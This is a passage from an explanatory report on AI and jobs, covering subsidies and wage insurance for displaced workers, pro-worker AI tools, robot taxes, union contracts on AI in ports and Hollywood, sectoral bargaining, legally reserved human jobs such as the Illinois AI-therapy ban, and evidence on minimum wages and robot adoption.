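| Situation | Wage before | Wage after | Worker's gain |
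|---|---|---|---|
| Employers compete for a limited number of workers | £15 | £20 | £5 |
| Plenty of people will do the job for £12 | £12 | £12 | £0 |
| A worker with a £12 outside option gets half the surplus | £13.50 | £16 | £2.50 |

In the first row, the price of AI determines the wage, as it does for replaceable workers in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. An employer who can get the work done by AI for £15 will pay up to £20 for a person who comes with a £5 subsidy, and competition between employers pushes the wage up to £20. In the second row, employers don't need to raise pay to attract staff, so they keep the £5 or pass it on to customers. Lower prices might still lead them to hire more people. The third row follows the bargaining formula.

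Workers can therefore receive the whole subsidy even if a machine could easily replace them, but not if other people could. Paying the subsidy directly to workers wouldn't change this. In the second row, people who were willing to work for £12 would accept £7 from the employer if they also got £5 from the government.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* suggests raising the money by taxing workers whose pay AI increases, such as the engineers who build it. In the paper's model, this tax wouldn't reduce output as a tax on AI would, but only because the model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax rate. To stop displaced workers' living standards from falling, the government would have to raise the rate at first but could lower it as AI made the economy richer. To give them an equal share of the gains, it would have to keep raising the rate.

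Lehr and Restrepo accept that a subsidy for displaced workers would be better than taxing automation, because firms could keep using the cheapest methods. However, it is hard to tell whether someone lost a job to a machine or because the firm was badly run. Wage insurance avoids this problem by helping anyone who loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one, whatever the cause. It usually covers part of the difference in pay for a limited time. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, recommends that governments try it on a small scale first.

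Compensating displaced workers in this way could be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the American government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 to provide the same benefit as their automation tax. The total would be many times what the government budgets for workers displaced by trade.

### AI that makes workers more useful

Governments could also influence which tools companies develop. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 a year in the United States:

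- An "automator" tells an untrained person exactly what to do. Airlines no longer need a mechanic's skills, so they stop paying for them.
- An "assistant" helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults and fill in the paperwork. It also lets beginners do work that used to require experience, which could lower the pay of experienced mechanics.
- A training tool called "Liftoff" teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newcomers don't take it from others.

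Only the last is clearly pro-worker, because it helps people move into new tasks. A tool that only makes people faster may not raise their pay. If electricians install cables twice as fast but the price of an installation falls by more than half, they earn less per hour.

One real example from Acemoglu and colleagues is an assistant built by the electrical company Schneider Electric, which suggests repairs based on photographs and records of past faults. Engineers reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time with it. The researchers expect it to increase demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages. If customers don't want many more reports, the company might need fewer engineers to write them.

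Acemoglu and colleagues think firms neglect such tools because automation looks more profitable, and because many AI researchers see machines that surpass people as the highest goal of their field. They propose nine policies, including public investment in AI for health care and education, research grants, more competition, a greater say for workers and looser licensing rules. They would also reduce the tax advantage of machines and protect workers' expertise from firms that use it without permission. The tax study by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo offers some theoretical support for redirecting research. If automation research takes resources away from research that would help workers more, redirecting it can be worthwhile even when taxes are already at their best level.

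The economist Joshua Gans objects that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it to more people could make it less valuable. By that standard, he argues, teaching everyone to read wasn't clearly pro-worker. He also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of tools well enough to know which to promote, and sees no clear connection between the nine policies and a specific market failure. His reading example shows that a technology can be very good for people without being pro-worker in this sense. A government that supported only tools that raised the value of existing skills could hold back others that would help more people.

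Tools that help workers can also make it easier to develop tools that replace them. Taxi drivers used to need detailed knowledge of their city, but ride-hailing apps made this unnecessary. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their pay fell relative to the average. Self-driving taxis now threaten the jobs that the apps created. An AI assistant could speed up the shift from helping workers to replacing them if its developer used workers' corrections to train a more independent version. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), which draws on interviews at German companies, cites critics who argue that automating work and assisting workers happen together and depend on each other.

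Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AI will often be more effective as a helper, because a helper can be useful without being right nearly all the time. But that depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs £500, and an electrician who would catch every mistake charges £30 to check each diagnosis. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, its mistakes cost an average of £50 per job, so the check is worth paying for. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they cost an average of £5, and the firm will do without the electrician.

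### Keeping pay up when machines can do everything

Suppose machines can do every job, and a government wants people to be able to earn £20 an hour. It could tax machines until an hour's worth of human work costs £20 when a machine does it, or it could subsidise employers who hire people by the difference between £20 and the machine's cost.

| Hourly cost of a machine | Tax needed | Hourly subsidy needed |
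|---|---|---|
| £15 | 33% | £5 |
| £5 | 300% | £15 |
| £1 | 1,900% | £19 |

In the last row, a 10% tax would be almost useless because it would raise the wage by only 10 pence. A 1,900% tax would keep people employed, but customers would pay £20 for work that could have cost £1, so they would buy much less of it. An earlier version of the model by Rebelo and colleagues also supports a robot tax only under partial automation.

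A subsidy would avoid that loss, since employers' costs would stay at £1 an hour. But for someone working 1,800 hours a year, it would cost the government £34,200, and the work would save only £1,800 of machine time. As with any job that a machine could do almost for free, the subsidy would make sense only if people valued the job for reasons other than pay.

Taxing AI would be more useful for raising money than for protecting jobs. If people spent half of national income on AI services, a 10% tax on that spending would raise about 5% of national income, which could help pay for public dividends or guaranteed jobs. Some people would use less AI because of the tax, but the resulting loss would be far smaller than under a tax high enough to make human workers competitive.

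Pro-worker research would no longer help in most jobs, because machines could also do any new tasks it created. The main exception is relational work. If AI did a nurse's paperwork, for example, the nurse would have more time for patients who wanted a person with them. Such research needn't reduce output, since the tools would let each nurse care for more people. But spending years developing an assistant for work that AI could soon do alone would be wasteful.

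## Union agreements and laws that keep people in jobs

Union agreements and laws can restrict an employer's choice between people and machines, while taxes and subsidies only change what each costs. Some rules give workers a say over how an employer uses AI, some give them part of the savings, and some require a human to do the job.

### A say, a share or a human requirement

Suppose a job costs a firm £30,000 a year and a machine could do it for £20,000.

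| Rule | Firm's saving in the first year | What happens to the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10,000 | It goes at once |
| Six months' notice and talks | £5,000 | It goes after six months, unless the talks change the plan |
| Half the saving goes to workers | £5,000 | It goes, and workers receive £5,000 a year |
| A person must do the job | £0 | It stays as long as the rule does |

A rule requiring a human worker protects the job best, but it costs the firm more as machines improve. If the machine's cost falls to £1,000, the rule costs the firm £29,000 a year, which gives it a much stronger reason to end the rule or get round it.

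American dockworkers' unions have sought both a share of the gains from automation and requirements to keep people in jobs. In 1960 the West Coast union let employers mechanise in return for about $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings for long-standing members. On the East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association has fought to keep people on the docks. Its members went on strike for three days in October 2024 and returned to work after employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years. The two sides settled their dispute over automation in January 2025.

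The resulting contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals. Employers can add semi-automated cranes if they hire one more worker for each. One person can often supervise several such cranes from a control room, so the hiring rule removes much of the labour saving. Employers still gain if the cranes fit more containers into the same space.

The previous contract also barred full automation, but it didn't prevent disputes. In June 2024 the union broke off talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to check in lorries without union labour. A port can automate a lot of work in small steps without becoming fully automated.

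### Hollywood's agreements since 2023

Film and television writers won their first rules on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios can't treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and they must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Rutgers reported that the contract also set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms. For example, a season of 13 or more episodes normally needs at least six writers.

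The writers kept these protections in a new four-year agreement that began in May 2026. According to a summary by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), studios must also tell the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss payment, but the summary includes no duty to pay. From 2027, more streaming and pay-television series will have to employ two writers during production, besides the showrunner who heads the series.

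The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the new terms as fairly light on AI. The guild's main aim was to rescue its health fund, which should receive at least $321 million more over the contract's four years. The guild negotiated during what Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) calls "industry contraction". It had counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous season, after streaming companies cut back and writers and actors went on strike. A staffing rule guarantees writers a place on each series but doesn't require studios to commission more series.

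In 2023, actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them. Their 2026 agreement deals with synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying a particular actor. Before the talks, people expected the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, to demand a payment equal to a human actor's fee whenever a studio used a synthetic performer. Studios wouldn't consider this "Tilly Tax", nicknamed after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

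A studio can give a human role to a synthetic performer only if this brings "significant additional value" compared with both a union actor and a digital replica of one. The studio must notify the union and negotiate. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed the fee an actor would have earned.

Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic performer $5,000. The Tilly Tax would have raised the synthetic performer's cost to $55,000, so no studio would have used one just to save money. Under the agreement, a studio with a 50% chance of losing $100,000 in arbitration faces an expected cost of $50,000, which is more than the $45,000 it would save. If it thinks the chance is only 20%, the expected cost is $20,000 and it will probably go ahead.

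The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so neither side can predict how the term would be applied. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that this uncertainty would deter studios and that the process would delay a production by about a month. But studios said their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, so the rule hasn't yet been tested in a case where a studio badly wanted to use one.

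Journalists at Politico have already enforced a rule about AI. The company introduced AI reporting tools without its union's permission, the tools made mistakes, and the union took the company to arbitration. Politico withdrew the tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The journalists' union has between 85 and 90 contracts that mention AI. At ZeniMax, a games company owned by Microsoft, managers must notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools, and under the contract AI should support workers instead of replacing them.

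### How many workers have such rules

In *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 about software that monitors workers or makes decisions about them, such as programs that record keystrokes or assign shifts. About 38% of members said their contract had at least one rule on such software, 42% didn't know, and the remaining 20% or so reported none. The most common rule, reported by 23%, was that employers must notify workers before introducing these tools.

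The other options were explanations of how employers use the data, limits on collecting it, and rights to see, correct or dispute it. All of these give workers a say over monitoring. The survey didn't cover sharing savings or keeping people in jobs, so it doesn't show how many members are protected against being replaced.

The survey also doesn't show that unions are winning more rules over time. Among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one such rule, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that the gap is only because members have had longer to learn what older contracts say. But the survey relied on members' knowledge of their contracts, which may be poor.

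Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a rule. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that employers concede more when a dispute would be expensive.

Most office workers exposed to AI have no union to negotiate for them. Unions represent 11.2% of American workers, but only 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% of those in finance, according to Axios.

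### Bargaining for a whole industry

In the United States, a union usually bargains with a single employer. If it wins a rule that makes delivering a parcel more expensive, customers can switch to a firm without the rule. Sectoral bargaining avoids this by setting minimum terms for every employer in an industry or region, including those whose workers aren't in a union. Customers pay more, but no firm in the industry can undercut the others by ignoring the agreement.

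The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* uses the car industry as an example. Since 2000, the Midwest, where unions are strong, has lost more than 200,000 car jobs, while the South has gained more than 60,000. A sectoral agreement might have kept some jobs from moving south. But even if every new southern job replaced a midwestern one, the move would explain only about 30% of the Midwest's loss. An agreement between American employers and unions wouldn't have stopped imports, and it would have stopped robots from replacing workers only if it had included rules about them.

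American law makes sectoral agreements difficult. Sherer and McNicholas (2026) explain in *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* that unions can propose joint bargaining to a group of employers but can't insist on it. Employers in some industries agree to it voluntarily, and one contract covers about 250 New York hotels and nearly 30,000 workers. Federal law also prevents states from creating sectoral bargaining for most private-sector employees. States can create it for workers whom federal law doesn't cover, as Massachusetts and California have done for rideshare drivers.

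States can also set up standards boards, on which workers, employers and officials recommend rules for an industry. OnLabor's *Building Worker Power in a Precarious Federal Landscape* gives California's fast-food council and Minnesota's nursing-home board as examples. The government decides whether to adopt a board's recommendations, so workers' influence depends more on who is in office than it does in union bargaining.

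Three American think tanks published proposals on AI and bargaining in late 2026:

- Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October, argues that having many union members in an industry is sometimes not enough to protect them. In separate modelling, Center for American Progress' *New Modeling Shows Sectoral Bargaining Could Dramatically Expand Union Coverage* finds that sectoral bargaining could more than double the share of workers with a collective agreement.
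- Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, from November, asks Congress to let states authorise joint bargaining with several employers over AI and related technology. It also discusses industry standards boards.
- Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, also from November, supports the PRO Act. This bill would penalise employers that break labour law and stop them from making staff attend meetings about unionisation.

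| Proposal | What it would change | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | Unions could set terms for whole industries | Needs unions that are already strong enough to negotiate them |
| Roosevelt Institute | States could allow joint bargaining over AI | Protection would stop at the borders of states that took part |
| Economic Policy Institute | Workers could form unions more easily | Employers without a union could still undercut the rest |

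The Roosevelt proposal requires the least from Congress, but limiting joint bargaining to AI could be awkward, because unions often accept a smaller pay rise in return for job security and couldn't easily make that trade if state law covered only half of it. The PRO Act and sectoral bargaining are compatible, and unions may need both. Sherer and McNicholas warn that workers receive the benefits of a sectoral agreement without having to join the union or pay for it, which can leave the union with too few members to enforce the terms. This matters particularly for AI because often only staff can tell whether software has taken over part of a job.

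### Jobs that the law reserves for people

A law can create a reserved role, a job that a human must do, even where workers have no union. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy. Licensed therapists can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The state said the law was meant to protect patients and the jobs of qualified therapists.

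The first reason, safety, has some force, because chatbots have sometimes given dangerous advice to people in distress. But a safety rule could allow products that passed a good trial. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues reported that people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot improved considerably more than people on a waiting list. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, and researchers monitored its messages, so it doesn't prove that unsupervised AI therapy is safe. However, the Illinois law would still require a licensed person even if later trials did prove it, and safety alone can't justify that requirement. The ban also leaves a large gap, since people can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot not sold as therapy.

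California's rule on health insurance has a better justification. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional can refuse to cover treatment because it isn't medically necessary. A patient then has someone to challenge, and that person can lose their licence. The rule is useful only if the professional examines the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected with the help of a computer system.

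New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, supposedly because of the risk of fire. The ban now mainly protects attendants' jobs. Drivers elsewhere pump their own petrol safely, and Oregon lifted most of its restrictions in 2023. Some New Jersey drivers like staying in the car, but stations could offer that service without a law.

These kinds of rule aren't always easy to tell apart. In 2019 the American railway regulator dropped a plan to require two-person train crews, saying it lacked evidence that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024 it adopted a two-person rule on safety grounds. Legislators could make a rule's purpose clearer by stating what evidence would justify ending it. A requirement that protects patients or passengers should lapse once machines alone do the job more safely, unless people also need someone to answer for the decision.

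### The firemen on diesel locomotives

American railways had already fought over a similar rule for 35 years. On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no boiler to drive them, but in 1937 the railways agreed to keep a fireman on most of them. The union argued that trains needed a second person to watch for signals and obstacles.

The agreement cost little while diesels were rare. By the late 1950s, diesels had replaced nearly all steam locomotives, and the railways said unnecessary firemen cost them about $200 million a year. This was roughly 2% of their revenue, or about a dollar per American. Few customers would have campaigned against such a small cost, but each fireman stood to lose a career.

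In 1959 the railways demanded an end to the rule requiring firemen on diesel locomotives. A presidential commission agreed in 1962 that freight and yard diesels didn't need them. Congress imposed arbitration in August 1963 to prevent a national strike, which it had never done before in peacetime. The arbitrators let the railways abolish about 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service, but firemen with at least ten years' service could keep their jobs until they left or retired. Those with less service got another job or severance pay. About 18,000 posts disappeared in two years. The dispute continued until 1972, when the union accepted that the remaining posts would go as people left, and the railways agreed to train firemen as engineers.

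The rule let many firemen finish their careers instead of losing their jobs in middle age, but it did not save the occupation and did little for railway workers in general. Employment at the large railways fell from about 1.2 million in 1950 to fewer than 600,000 in 1970, as diesels needed less maintenance and lorries, cars and planes took away traffic.

Cutting jobs only as people leave avoids layoffs but is slow. If 5% of the remaining staff leave each year, 60% of the posts remain after ten years and 36% after 20. If machines could do all the work within five years, the employer would keep paying for unnecessary posts long afterward. Severance pay would probably be cheaper, and workers might prefer it to spending decades in an unnecessary job.

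### Do higher labour costs speed up automation?

The main objection to these rules is that they make workers more expensive, which encourages firms to buy machines. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors, provides the best recent evidence. The study linked imports of industrial robots to American census records of manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2021, and compared similar firms on either side of state borders, where minimum wages differed. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average.

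That is a relative increase, so it can be small in absolute terms. If 1% of plants would otherwise have adopted robots, about 1.08% would after the rise. But the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, because Fortune (2026) reports similar findings from Turkey, China and Germany. In Germany, plants with many people in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to respond to the new minimum wage by adopting robots.

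The study doesn't measure what happened to employment. Economists still disagree about whether minimum wages reduce it, as City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* describes. Arindrajit Dube and his co-authors find little or no effect, while David Neumark and Antonio Rodriguez-Lopez dispute their methods. The results for robots may understate the response to AI, because a firm can subscribe to software much faster than it can rebuild a production line.

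Higher wages don't always encourage automation. In the earlier monopsony example, the firm chose a £25 machine over a £21 worker only because hiring the worker meant raising everyone else's pay too. With a minimum wage of £21, it would have to pay everyone that much anyway, so it would hire the worker. The robot study suggests this isn't the usual result in American manufacturing, but it could happen where employers have a lot of power over pay.

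The objection is also weaker against rules that don't raise ordinary pay. A payment that a firm owes only if it automates makes automation less attractive, as in the earlier example of severance pay. A right to notice costs the firm little if it keeps its staff. A rule that a person must do a job can stop a firm from automating it, but the firm may move the work, automate other jobs or close. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that strong worker rights lead firms to choose AI that complements their staff's skills, and gives Deutsche Telekom as an example. We can't tell from one company how often this happens, particularly one in a country where works councils already have legal powers.

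### Competitors, customers and newcomers

Rules that require human workers last longest where customers have no good alternative. Ships can't easily avoid every port from Maine to Texas, so the dockworkers' rule is fairly secure. Hollywood's rules are less secure because people can watch videos by foreign studios and online creators who haven't signed the agreements. A sectoral agreement would cover more American producers but not foreign ones. A law can also cover foreign producers if it applies to everything companies sell in a place, as the Illinois ban does, but the government then has to find and punish foreign websites.

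Customers also pay for protected jobs. If a rule adds 20% to the price of something that takes up 1% of a household's budget, the household's costs rise by only 0.2%. Defenders can reasonably call this a small price for someone else's livelihood. But if every industry had such a rule, the household's costs would rise by 20%, and protected workers would lose much of their gain by paying for one another's protection. The burden can also fall on the people who need a service most. For example, a law that guarantees a human therapist doesn't help someone who can't afford one.

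Newcomers may lose the most. When employers protect existing staff and cut posts only as people leave, nobody new gets in. Licensing can have a similar effect. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated in 2019 that it reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Even the writers' 2026 agreement is harder on people starting out, because WGA members will need to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for health cover from July 2027, up from $46,759 when the deal was made.

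The firemen's union excluded people much more deliberately. It didn't admit Black workers, and in 1941 it made a deal with southern railways that limited Black workers to half of the firemen's jobs in each district and gave new vacancies to white men until that limit was met. The Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that a union had to represent all workers in the occupation fairly, including those it refused to admit.

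Unions could instead use these rules to bring people in, by requiring employers to fill some protected posts with trainees. The new requirement for two writers during production could help if studios use it to give less experienced writers a chance to learn. Removing job protections wouldn't necessarily help young people either, since American employers have been hiring fewer of them for office jobs exposed to automation, where very few workers are in a union.
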